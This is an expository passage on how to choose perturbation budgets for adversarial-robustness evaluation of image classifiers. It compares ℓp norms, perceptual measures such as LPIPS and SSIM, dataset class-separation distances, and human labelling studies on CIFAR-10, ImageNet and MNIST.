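On CIFAR-10, an attacker who changes values by the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 each would use up the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 after changing about 254 of an image's 3,072 values. But an attacker who uses the whole ℓ2 budget on a single value can change it by almost sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither budget contains the other, so neither is stricter overall. The last column also shows why an ℓ2 budget does not transfer between datasets. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over a large ImageNet picture changes each value by a third of one storage step.

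Robustness in one norm carries over only partly to another. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested CIFAR-10 networks against perturbations of size 8/255 in ℓ∞ and size 1 in ℓ2, which is twice the usual ℓ2 budget. A network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations scored 49.0% in ℓ∞ and 19.2% in ℓ2. A network trained on ℓ2 perturbations scored 39.5% in ℓ∞ and 47.8% in ℓ2.

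Which of two changes is larger can also depend on the norm. Tramèr and colleagues show an MNIST 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Even if each of those pixels goes from black to white, the ℓ2 size is at most √20, or about 4.5. A change of 0.3 to every pixel has an ℓ2 size of 8.4. An ℓ2 budget of 5 would therefore allow the new digit but not the uniform change. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 would allow the uniform change but forbid any pixel from switching fully between black and white. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network was still quite accurate at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, but they remarked that perturbations of that size could confuse a person.

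A tester can rule out the most concentrated changes by limiting both the total change and the change to any one value. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) studied attacks with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes but lets an attacker put all of the change into a few values. It added a cap on the change to any one value and found that the attacks kept much of their success on standard models.

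### Equal distances that people see differently

Tramèr and colleagues give two ImageNet examples in which the ℓ2 norm fails badly. They make two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, one with the bird replaced by a pineapple and the other with random noise added to the whole picture. Both are at an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original. People would call the first a pineapple, while Tramèr and colleagues describe the noise in the second as imperceptible. They do the same with a photograph of a hermit crab, replacing the crab with a strawberry at an ℓ2 distance of 22.

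The ℓ2 norm adds up squared changes regardless of where they are or what they depict. A classifier robust to every change of size 19 must call the pineapple a goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues expect this problem in any dataset with small objects, because a small ℓ2 change is enough to cover a small object. The ℓ∞ norm has similar failures. They cite a perturbation of 16/255 that can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain (also an ImageNet class), whereas random noise of the same size depicts nothing.

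To find out whether some other value of p matches human vision better, Sen and colleagues devised an experiment that could test every p at once. They showed people a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and let them strengthen a perturbation one step at a time with the arrow keys. Each participant stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. In most trials, each step shifted a fixed set of colour values by another 1/255. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who responded correctly to four trials with a sudden, obvious change.

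If people judge visibility by any ℓp norm, then by the formula a × s^(1/p) they should notice two perturbations that change the same number of values at the same strength a. On the cat, people typically noticed a change to 288 red values at a strength of 62 when the values were scattered over the picture, but at 37 when they were around the eyes. Colour also mattered. On the panda, a change to the red values of 288 scattered pixels became visible at 57.5, but a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values, became visible at 31. Both differences were statistically significant, so no ℓp norm can correctly describe how people judge visibility.

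In one case people even found the larger perturbation harder to see. A change to a central box of the panda picture, covering 30,603 values, became visible at a strength of 6, while the same kind of change to all 268,203 values became visible only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that people noticed the edge of the box.

People who can switch back to the original also seem able to see PGD noise well below the usual budget of 8/255, at least on a photograph as large as the macaw one. On that photograph, people noticed a PGD perturbation at an ℓ2 size of about 1,049 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is a typical change of only about 2/255 per value. They noticed a change of equal strength across the whole picture only at about 8.5/255.

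Three alternatives to pixel norms also failed. The first, earth mover's distance, measures how much brightness has to shift to turn one image's histogram into the other's. The second, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images. The third is the distance between the two images in the final hidden layer of a neural network. Of all the measures tested, the ℓ3 norm varied least at the point where people noticed a change, but it still varied considerably. The experiment used only three photographs, and it measured when a change becomes visible, so it cannot show how large a change can be without altering the label.

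### Why no simple distance can match the labels exactly

Tramèr and colleagues turn the goldfinch problem into a general definition. A distance is aligned with the label oracle if, for every input x, every input x₁ with the same label as x and every input x₂ with a different label,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

Distance-oracle misalignment occurs when an input is at least as close to some input with a different label as it is to some input with the same label. Under an aligned distance, a 3 would be closer to every other 3, in any handwriting, than to any 5. The goldfinch pair shows misalignment because the noisy goldfinch and the pineapple are equally far from the original image.

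If the distance is misaligned at x, some image with the same label is at least as far from x as some image with a different label. Any ε small enough to exclude the differently labeled image also leaves the same-label image untested, so changing ε cannot solve the problem. Solving it requires a better distance, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfectly aligned one is as hard as constructing a classifier that agrees with the oracle everywhere.

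Their proof works in both directions. Suppose someone has an aligned distance for handwritten digits. They store one labelled image of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest stored one. If the new image is a 3, the definition guarantees that it is closer to the stored 3 than to the other nine stored images. This nearest-neighbour classifier therefore never makes a mistake, although it has seen only ten examples.

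Someone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. Two images with the same label would then always be closer than two with different labels, so the distance would be aligned.

This second distance would not help much in setting a budget. At any ε below 1, the attacker could replace a 3 with any other 3, so testing robustness would mean testing the whole task of recognizing digits. The distance also already contains a perfect classifier, so a tester who had it would not need the model under test.

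Despite the lemma, a misaligned norm can give a fair benchmark if ε is small enough. Fairness requires only that the correct label stay the same within ε of each test image, which is a much weaker condition than alignment. However, a small ε leaves larger label-preserving changes untested.

Even a perfect measure of visible difference would not be aligned with the labels people assign. A thick, slanted 3 looks quite different from a thin, upright one, while a 3 and an 8 may differ by one short stroke. Better models of human vision can therefore help a tester find changes that people will not notice, but they are not enough to determine which visible changes preserve the label.

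### Learned perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues aim to replace the norm with a distance that follows human vision more closely. They define the perceptual threat model as the set of all changes to a natural image that people cannot perceive. Let d* be the true perceptual distance between two images. The attacker can use any image x′ for which d*(x, x′) is below the threshold at which people notice a difference, which may vary from image to image. Nobody can calculate d*, so they approximate it with Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which other researchers introduced in 2018.

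LPIPS compares how a neural network responds to two images. The network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a grid with a list of numbers, called activations, at every position. LPIPS scales each of these lists to length 1, divides each layer by the square root of its number of positions, and joins all the layers into one long list, φ(x). The distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists:

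d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The original version of LPIPS also weights the activations to fit a dataset of human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out. Their budget is a limit on the distance d, such as 0.5 for CIFAR-10. LPIPS distances depend on the weights and on the network that supplies the activations, so values from different set-ups are not directly comparable.

PGD does not work unchanged with such a budget because there is no simple rule for moving an image back inside it. One of their two replacements, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, lets the image leave the allowed region but subtracts from its objective a penalty proportional to how far outside the image is. If the image ends up outside, the attack multiplies the penalty by ten and tries again, for up to five rounds in total. It then pulls any image still outside back to the limit.

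To check LPIPS against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an ImageNet photograph and then a second picture, each for one second with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and asked whether the two were the same. The altered pictures came from seven attacks at three strengths each, including ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, slight spatial warping, recolouring and the two attacks on LPIPS itself. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. People called identical pictures different only 4.1% of the time.

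When LPIPS used activations from AlexNet, an early image classifier, an attack's average LPIPS distance correlated closely with how often people noticed the attack (r = 0.94). Even an untrained network did better than the ℓ2 norm.

This result is compatible with the failure of network features in the experiment by Sen and colleagues. They used only the last hidden layer of a different network, whereas LPIPS uses every layer. They also set a stricter test, which required the distance at which people noticed a perturbation to be the same for every kind of perturbation. A correlation between averages can be high even when the distance is wrong for many individual images, which matters because a budget applies to each image.

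A budget in LPIPS can cover several kinds of change. Spatial warping and recolouring can be hard to see and still be very large in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance, so a norm budget wide enough to include them would also include drastic changes. Laidlaw and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on LPIPS perturbations, then measured the share of images the networks still classified correctly under every one of four attacks they had not trained on (ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and recolouring). The best LPIPS-trained network scored 27.8%. A network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations scored 1.0%, and the best of the networks trained on all four attacks scored 21.4%.

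This broader robustness came with lower accuracy on clean images and under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. The network that scored 27.8% reached 71.6% and 28.7% on these two measures, while the ℓ∞-trained network reached 86.8% and 49.0%. When the network under training also supplied the activations for LPIPS, clean accuracy was 82.4% and accuracy against all four attacks was 21.9%. None of these networks was robust to the full perceptual budget, and the Lagrangian attack reduced the best one's accuracy to 9.8%.

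LPIPS has more basic weaknesses as a way to choose a budget. Participants in the study said whether two pictures looked different but were not asked what the pictures showed, so the study does not establish an LPIPS limit that preserves the label. The perceptual threat model also excludes visible changes that preserve the label, such as a sticker in the corner of a photograph.

Using one neural network to limit attacks on another carries a further risk. Attacks succeed because networks respond to images differently from people, and an attack with an LPIPS budget may find images whose LPIPS distance doesn't match how different they look to people. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a measure can stop being useful once someone optimizes against it. The high correlation Laidlaw and colleagues found is somewhat reassuring because it includes images from two attacks that optimize directly against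 LPIPS. But they tested only three attack strengths, so a larger budget would need its own check.

### Perceptual limits in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers keep the ℓ∞ budget and also report LPIPS. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, measured an average LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. The standard deviation at 8/255 was 0.07, nearly as large as the average, so the same budget distorted some images far more than others. *RAID* does not call any of its perturbations imperceptible, because a low LPIPS shows only that the measured distortion is low.

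These numbers are easier to interpret alongside those for ordinary image processing. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for an attack at 8/255, compared with 0.006 for saving the same picture again as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for trimming two pixels and resizing. By this measure, the attack was about as large as a harmless crop, though close inspection revealed it in a minority of images.

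The type of attack also affects perceptual distance. *VeilLens* (2026) compared two methods at 8/255 on 100 street scenes and found that the first had 7.7 times the LPIPS of the second. It attributes the gap to area, because the first method changed 99.3% of the pixels and the second 61.3%. But the first changed only 1.6 times as many pixels, so the pattern of the changes probably contributed as well. When *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* capped the change per value at 4/255 on ImageNet, the median LPIPS of one ℓ1 attack fell by about 68%. For another attack, a cap of 8/255 reduced the median by about 38%.

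*ARMOR++* (2026), which attacks detectors of faked images, builds a perceptual measure into the budget itself. An image x′ is allowed only if

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and SSIM(x, x′) ≥ τ

where τ is the lowest acceptable similarity. The attack enforces the ℓ∞ limit exactly, by clipping each value. It has no equally simple way to enforce the SSIM limit, so it lowers the score of candidates that fall short, and τ works as a strong preference more than a guarantee. SSIM is also one of the measures that failed to match people's judgements in the experiment by Sen and colleagues.

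*VIP* (2025), which alters images to hide parts of them from vision-language models, sets no budget in its main experiments. When it did impose an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, image quality was worse than with no limit. The paper attributes this to differences in texture across the image. A change that disappears in grass or gravel stands out against a clear sky, so a single limit for the whole image can push the attack towards smooth areas, where people see changes most easily.

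## Estimating an upper limit on the budget from the dataset

After choosing a norm, a tester still has to choose ε. The largest safe value depends on where people's labels change, but asking people to label perturbed images is slow. A dataset can give a rough estimate faster because its images already have labels. If even the closest two images with different labels are far apart, a small budget around each image might be safe.

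### Halving the distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, turned this idea into a measurement. They call data r-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. Balls of radius r around such a pair can touch but not overlap. If they did overlap, a classifier would have to give any image in the overlap two different labels to pass the standard test.

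They computed exact nearest-neighbour distances in ℓ∞ for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and Restricted ImageNet (a nine-class subset of ImageNet).

| Dataset | Budget Yang and colleagues used | Smallest distance between training examples with different labels | Smallest distance from a test example to a training example with a different label | Half the smallest training distance |
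|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

The halved distances in the last column exceed the budgets in all four rows. They also exceed the larger budgets that other researchers usually choose, 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for ImageNet.

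The smallest distance between images with different labels depends on a single pair, so one labelling error can make it useless. SVHN contains an image that appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, so the smallest distance is zero. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training examples, which raised it to 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, they set aside three images that appeared twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. These removals are reasonable for finding the typical gap between classes, but they also discard some of the images whose labels are least certain.

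### Why separated classes allow a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are r-separated, some classifier is right on every example and keeps its answer everywhere within r. Their proof constructs it. For each class i, let

f(x)ᵢ = dist(x, class i) / r

where dist(x, class i) is the distance from x to the nearest member of the class. The classifier picks the class with the smallest f(x)ᵢ.

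An example x with true class y is at distance 0 from its own class, so f(x)_y = 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so its value is at least 2. If an attacker moves x to a point x′ at most r away, the distance to any class changes by at most r, by the triangle inequality, so each value changes by at most 1. The value for y is then at most 1, and the value for any other class is at least 1. The classifier still predicts y, apart from a possible tie when x′ is exactly r from x.

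On CIFAR-10, the closest two images with different labels are 54/255 apart. After an attack with a budget of 8/255, an image is at most 8/255 from its own class and at least 46/255 from every other class, which leaves a wide gap for the classifier's decision boundary.

Chowdhury and Urner show that the condition is also necessary. If any classifier has zero constant-in-the-ball risk at radius r, inputs with different labels must be at least 2r apart.

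Yang and colleagues used the theorem to dispute claims that robustness must reduce accuracy. A well-known theoretical example of this tradeoff applies only when the budget is at least the distance between the class averages, and they argue that real budgets are far smaller.

The theorem does not show how to find the classifier from training data. When Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the CIFAR-10 test images, it reached 99.99% accuracy on them under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.031. Their adversarially trained network, trained on the training images alone, scored about 93% under attack on those images and 43.5% on the test images. Their best result on the test images, 52.3%, came from TRADES with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

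### Why the halved distance is too generous

The theorem applies to the images in the dataset, or to all images that the data source could produce if the dataset represents them well. An attacker can also submit images that no camera would have produced. People can still label many of these, but the calculation does not account for where those labels change.

Suppose the closest 3 and 5 in a dataset are 0.74 apart, and people stop seeing a 3 once the image has moved 0.1 towards the 5. Half the distance between them, 0.37, is well past that point, so the constructed classifier would pass the test by labelling as 3 some images that people read as a 5.

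The halved distance gives an upper limit. If people would read every image on the straight path from the 3 to the 5 as one of those two digits, the reading must switch somewhere on the path, and that point is within 0.37 of at least one end. A budget above 0.37 is therefore unsafe for at least one of the two images, and a smaller budget may or may not be safe. The argument is weaker for photographs, because a blend of a dog and a truck may not look like any particular object. Collecting more images can lower the smallest distance but cannot raise it.

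People do relabel some images at smaller budgets on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues' 10% estimate for CIFAR-10 was for a budget of 8/255, less than a third of 27/255.

Yang and colleagues show in their appendix how little the distance can depend on the labels. They assigned labels at random and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between training examples with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, and the smallest distance from a test example to a training example with a different label fell to 0.098. Both are still more than twice the usual budget of 8/255, so CIFAR-10 would pass the check even with random labels. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476.

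Yang and colleagues read the experiment differently. They correctly point out that the smallest distances shrink under random labels, which shows that images of the same class tend to be closer together. On MNIST the drop is large, from 0.737 to 0.231. But given the CIFAR-10 result, passing the check at 8/255 is very weak evidence of where people's labels change. Passing mainly reflects how thinly 50,000 images are spread over 3,072 dimensions.

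The ℓ∞ norm adds to the problem because it measures only the largest difference at any pixel. On MNIST, the average ℓ∞ distance to the nearest digit with a different label is 0.990, nearly the maximum of 1. A single pixel that is white in one digit and black in the other gives a distance of 1, so two digits that differ by one short stroke can be as far apart as two that differ in every line.

### Testing with noise at the halved distance

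Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, used the halved distance to set the strength of random noise. They wanted a noise level that came from the data and did not require anyone to decide which changes are imperceptible. Their class separation distance is the smallest distance between examples with different labels, and for the CIFAR-10 training and test images together it is 54/255. They added uniform random noise of up to 27/255 to each value and computed

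MSCR = (accuracy with noise − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy

MSCR stands for minimal separation corruption robustness. Siedel and colleagues interpret a negative MSCR as an avoidable loss, because Yang and colleagues' theorem implies that a classifier could label all the noisy images correctly.

An ordinary network scored 91.7% on clean images and 59.3% on noisy ones, for an MSCR of −35%. A network trained on images with noise of up to 27/255 scored 86.1% on clean images and 88.2% on noisy ones, for an MSCR of +2.5%. The MSCR can be positive because noise sometimes moves a misclassified image to the correct side of the model's decision boundary.

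Siedel and colleagues did not see accuracy fall sharply beyond the halved distance, as might be expected if it marked a real limit. The distance was also a poor guide to the best amount of training noise. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy peaked when the training noise was about a tenth of the halved distance, although the gain over ordinary training was only 0.25 percentage points and not statistically significant. On a two-dimensional dataset, the best training noise was nearly twice the halved distance.

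Random noise is also far weaker than an attack of the same size. Their ordinary network kept 89.2% accuracy under noise of up to 0.03, whereas in Yang and colleagues' experiments, PGD at 0.031 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network of a similar design to 0%. A label that survives random noise of 27/255 may therefore still change under a perturbation chosen to change it.

### Choosing a radius from the margin rate

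Strict separation lets one close pair determine the budget for the whole dataset. Chowdhury and Urner relax it by asking how many inputs lie near a label change. For a Bayes optimal classifier h, the margin rate is

M(r) = Pr[ ∃ x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ < r and h(x′) ≠ h(x) ]

This is the probability that a randomly drawn input has a differently labelled point within distance r. Many classifiers can be equally accurate on the data but differ elsewhere, so Chowdhury and Urner use the one that assigns each point outside the data to the nearest class.

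If the Bayes optimal classifier agrees with people and every image has a label, M(ε) is essentially the share of inputs with ε*(x) below ε, and this share also bounds the error in an ordinary benchmark score.

Their theorem says how to use the margin rate. Choose a tolerance t, such as 0.02, and a radius r for which M(r) ≤ t. Then:

- The most accurate classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk within t of the lowest possible.
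- The classifier with the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk has an ordinary error within t of the lowest possible.
- If every input has one certain label, these two classifiers disagree on at most a share t of inputs.

To prove this, let β be the lowest possible ordinary error. The most accurate classifier fails the robust test on inputs it gets wrong, which have probability β, and on inputs close to its own boundary, which add at most t. Its robust risk is therefore at most β + t. The most robust classifier has the lowest robust risk, so its risk is also at most β + t. Its ordinary error cannot exceed its robust risk, because an attacker can leave the input alone, so that error is at most β + t too. When the labels are certain, β is 0 and the most accurate classifier is always right, so the share of inputs on which the two classifiers disagree is the most robust classifier's error, which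 is at most t.

In the one-dimensional example, M(r) = r, so a tolerance of 0.02 allows a radius of 0.02.

The third guarantee can fail badly when labels are uncertain. In one of Chowdhury and Urner's constructions, points are spread evenly over two separate rectangles, each running from a height of −1 to 1. If the label is 1 for 51% of points in the upper halves and 49% in the lower halves, the most accurate classifier outputs 1 above height 0 and 0 below it, with an error of 0.49. At a radius of 0.02, its constant-in-the-ball risk is 0.5002, because every point within 0.02 of height 0 also counts as an error. A classifier that outputs 0 on the whole left rectangle and 1 on the whole right one has a slightly lower risk of 0.5, even though it disagrees with the most accurate classifier on half of all points.

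A radius that is too large can cause the same disagreement even when the labels are certain. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, 0 with the label 0 and 1 with the label 1. At a radius of 0.51, just over half the distance between them, the balls around the inputs overlap. No classifier can be correct throughout both balls, so the lowest possible adversarial risk is 0.5. A classifier that always predicts the same label achieves this risk, although it is wrong on half the data.

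At a radius of 0.51, however, a classifier that switches at 0.6 has the same risk and labels both inputs correctly. The disagreement is possible just above half the distance between the inputs, but in this example it is unavoidable only when the radius exceeds the full distance of 1. Every accurate classifier then fails at both inputs, while a constant one fails at only one. Chowdhury and Urner state their result for any radius above the safe one, but their printed proof uses two points closer together than the radius.

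The margin rate is a better basis for a budget than the smallest distance, because a few ambiguous images cannot reduce the budget to zero. But computing it requires the optimal labels of points between the examples, which the dataset does not include.

### A separate radius for each input

A single radius can be too small for most inputs even when it is right for the closest pair. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate this with four equally likely points in a plane, labelled 1 if their height is at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

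| Point | Label | Distance to nearest point with the other label | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1.1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

The left pair limits a uniform radius to 0.1. A classifier with a flat boundary at height 1 passes the test for that radius at all four points, but on the right its boundary is only 0.1 above the lower point, even though the two points there are 1.1 apart. A classifier whose boundary steps up to 1.45 on the right would leave 0.55 between the boundary and each of those points, yet both classifiers pass the uniform test equally.

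If each point's radius is its own halved distance, the flat classifier fails at (1, 0.9), because the ball around that point reaches up to 1.45. Its adaptive robust loss is therefore 0.25, while the stepped classifier's is 0.

Chowdhury and Urner also use these radii in training by adding random points from each example's ball with that example's label. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained this way still approaches perfect accuracy as data accumulate, if labels are certain and the radius is at most half the distance. Their guarantee requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as 3 to the power of the number of dimensions, so it offers no practical assurance for images.

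Their experiments used small datasets and a larger fraction, two-thirds of the distance. On a heart disease dataset, that fraction lowered a small network's error from 16.3% to 14.0%, while a fixed radius of 2 raised it to 34.9%.

On image benchmarks, these radii would be much too large. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image is 0.479 on CIFAR-10, so the average radius, at half that distance, would be about 61/255, more than seven times the usual budget. On MNIST, the average radius would be 0.495, almost enough to turn any digit into a uniform grey square. Giving each input its own radius solves the problem of a single close pair, but a radius based on the nearest differently labelled example is reliable only if the dataset covers the inputs well.

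### Limits from label uncertainty

The data can also help estimate the highest score any classifier could reach at a given budget. If that score is low, either the budget is too large or the labels are too uncertain. CIFAR-10H (Peterson et al., 2019) helps with this estimate because it contains labels from multiple human annotators for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which show how often people disagree about an unperturbed image.

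Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, start from the exact-in-the-ball risk, which is the probability that an input lies within ε of E, the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. An attacker succeeds at every such input. If every realistic classifier is wrong on at least a share α of inputs, the lowest possible risk comes from the set of that size that grows least when expanded by ε in all directions.

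Earlier work searched for that set without looking at labels, which can put the errors in implausible places. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a classifier is wrong on 2.5% of inputs and the budget is 0.1. Errors between 0 and 0.05, next to the boundary, expand to cover 12.5% of inputs. Errors between 0.95 and 1 expand to cover only 7.5%, because the inputs end at 1. A search that ignores labels would choose the second set, even though no reasonable classifier would be wrong there.

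Zhang and Evans therefore require the errors to fall where people are unsure. They define the label uncertainty of an image x with the dataset label c as

1 − p(c|x) + max over y ≠ c of p(y|x)

where p(y|x) is the share of annotators who chose y. If 90% of annotators agree with the label "cat" and 10% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.2. An even split gives 1, and an image that everyone gives the same different label scores 2. More than 80% of CIFAR-10 test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7.

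The leading robust models make their mistakes on images with less certain labels. The average label uncertainty of the images they misclassified was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Zhang and Evans required an average of at least 0.17 in their search. For classifiers with a clean error of at least 8%, they estimated a limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 of about 82%, down from 90% when they didn't use labels. The best model at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%.

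This limit has become less relevant as models have improved. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 count has a clean error of 6.4%, so the 8% assumption doesn't cover it. The search is also heuristic. It builds a set by adding one box at a time, so it could miss a better set that would raise the limit.

The limit comes entirely from the assumption that classifiers will keep making some mistakes on uncertain images. A classifier that always agreed with the true labelling would have no exact-in-the-ball errors at any budget. The 82% figure is therefore not evidence that a budget of 8/255 changes labels.

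The human labels still help interpret a score. When Zhang and Evans had one robust model abstain on the 2% of images with uncertainty above 0.7, its clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% and its robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. So the most ambiguous images explain only a small part of the model's failures. Zhang and Evans also tried to find doubtful labels automatically from a model's predicted probabilities, but the images this method flagged did not match the ones people found uncertain.

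### Limits from overlapping classes

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* derives a limit from the constant-in-the-ball test. The Bayes error is the lowest ordinary error any classifier can achieve:

β = E[ 1 − max over k of p(k|x) ]

The Bayes error is above zero wherever the same input can have more than one label. The robust test adds to this uncertainty because it applies each input's label to all its neighbours. The paper models this effect by blurring the data, so that each point receives a mixture of the labels within ε of it. Blurring cannot reduce the Bayes error, because when label mixtures are averaged, the largest label share in the result is at most the average of their largest shares.

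In the one-dimensional example with a budget of 0.1, the input 0.05 certainly has the label 1 before blurring. Its neighbours run from −0.05 to 0.15, and a quarter of them have the label 0, so after blurring it has the label 1 with probability 0.75. Across all inputs, blurring raises the Bayes error from 0 to 0.025.

The upper limit on robust accuracy is then one minus the unavoidable error, which has two parts. All inputs within ε of the blurred boundary fail, and the others fail as often as their blurred labels differ from the most common one. In the example, only the inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 fail, so the unavoidable error is 0.10. This equals the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk that any classifier can achieve there.

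The calculation also works well when the distribution is known. On Moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, the limit was 85.72% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. A network trained for certified robustness reached 84.24%.

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so the paper estimated it for CIFAR-10 using kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability around each example and adds up the bumps. The resulting upper limit on certified accuracy at a budget of 2/255 was 67.49%, compared with 62.84% for the best certified result in 2023.

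That limit is hard to reconcile with later scores. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's count has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, a budget four times as large. The limit and this score could both be correct only if AutoAttack missed successful perturbations on at least 7.8% of the test images. More likely, the estimated limit is too low.

The distances between CIFAR-10 images support the same conclusion. The closest pair with different labels is 54/255 apart, so balls of radius 2/255 around images with different labels are far from overlapping. Most of the overlap in the estimate must therefore come from the width of the bumps.

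The same dataset thus appears to allow a perfect classifier at 27/255 under the separation check and to rule out even 68% robust accuracy at 2/255 under the density estimate. The results differ because the separation check treats the space between examples as empty, while the density estimate models overlapping classes there. Only labels for images in that space could show which is closer to the truth.

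The paper also gives a stricter limit, under which a classifier cannot be robust at any input whose label is at all uncertain. It notes that annotators disagreed on more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10H. If their answers reflect the true probabilities, this limit would be below 67% even with a budget of zero. Ordinary classifiers score above 90% on the dataset's own labels, so the stricter limit cannot be compared with benchmark scores.

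Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, studied a less strict test that lets the model's answer differ on up to a fraction κ of the perturbations within the ball. They proved that the best classifier gives each input the most common answer around it, and that the upper limit on accuracy rises as κ grows. In the one-dimensional example, with κ = 0.1 and a budget of 0.1, the perfect classifier fails on 8% of inputs instead of 10%.

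This makes the test fairer when only a few perturbations within the budget change the label, because a correct model can change its prediction for those without losing credit. But a model also loses no credit for being wrong on a few perturbations that don't change the label, and an attacker needs only one of them.

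## Searching for small perturbations that change the true label

A tester can check a proposed budget ε by looking for a counterexample. If people read the test image x as a 3 and read some image within ε of it as a 5, the budget is too large for x. Failing to find such an image doesn't prove that the budget is small enough, because a better search might have found one.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, without a perturbation budget. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. It converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the classifier backwards to produce a picture. The picture looked like the second image, but the classifier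 gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A gradient search produced similar pictures for ResNet-152, a conventional network.

A classifier can therefore ignore much of what people see in an image. But these pictures do not test a budget, because the two images may be entirely different. Jacobsen and colleagues added a limit on the size of the change in a 2019 paper, and Tramèr and colleagues extended the attack a year later.

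### Moving a digit towards another class

The attack works on MNIST and needs no access to any model. Suppose the test image is an 8.

1. Collect the training images with any other label, leaving out the 20% that are least typical of their class.
2. Make many versions of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 of the 28 pixels, shearing it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. The attack assumes that none of this changes which digit people see.
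3. Find the version closest to the 8 in the chosen norm. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' illustrations, it is a 3.
4. Change the 8 to make it more like that 3.
5. Ask people what the result shows.

In ℓ0, the attack first marks the pixels where the 8 and the 3 differ by more than half the brightness range. It groups these pixels into regions and tries every combination of regions, because some of the differences aren't needed to change the digit. In the illustration, the 8 became a 3 without the extra pixels at the bottom of the training image. A generative model of digits scores how plausible each candidate is as a member of the new class, so nobody has to inspect them all. This pruning halved the number of changed pixels on average. The median successful image differed from the original in 25 of its 784 pixels.

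The ℓ∞ version is simpler. It fixes the new class in advance, because some pairs of classes are more convincing than others (a 1 always becomes a 7 or a 4). It then moves each pixel towards its value in the target image by up to ε. At ε = 0.4, a white pixel that is black in the target falls from 1 to 0.6, and a black pixel that is white in the target rises from 0 to 0.4.

Because human labels are expensive, Tramèr and colleagues chose an attack that does not depend on the model, so that the same labelled images can be used to test any number of models.

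### What people saw in the altered digits

The researchers drew 100 random test digits and attacked them under the ℓ0 norm, and under the ℓ∞ norm at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. One researcher also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label and that label differed from the original. The evaluators agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits.

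| Budget | Label changed, automated attack | Label changed, hand-made images |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, no fixed limit | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

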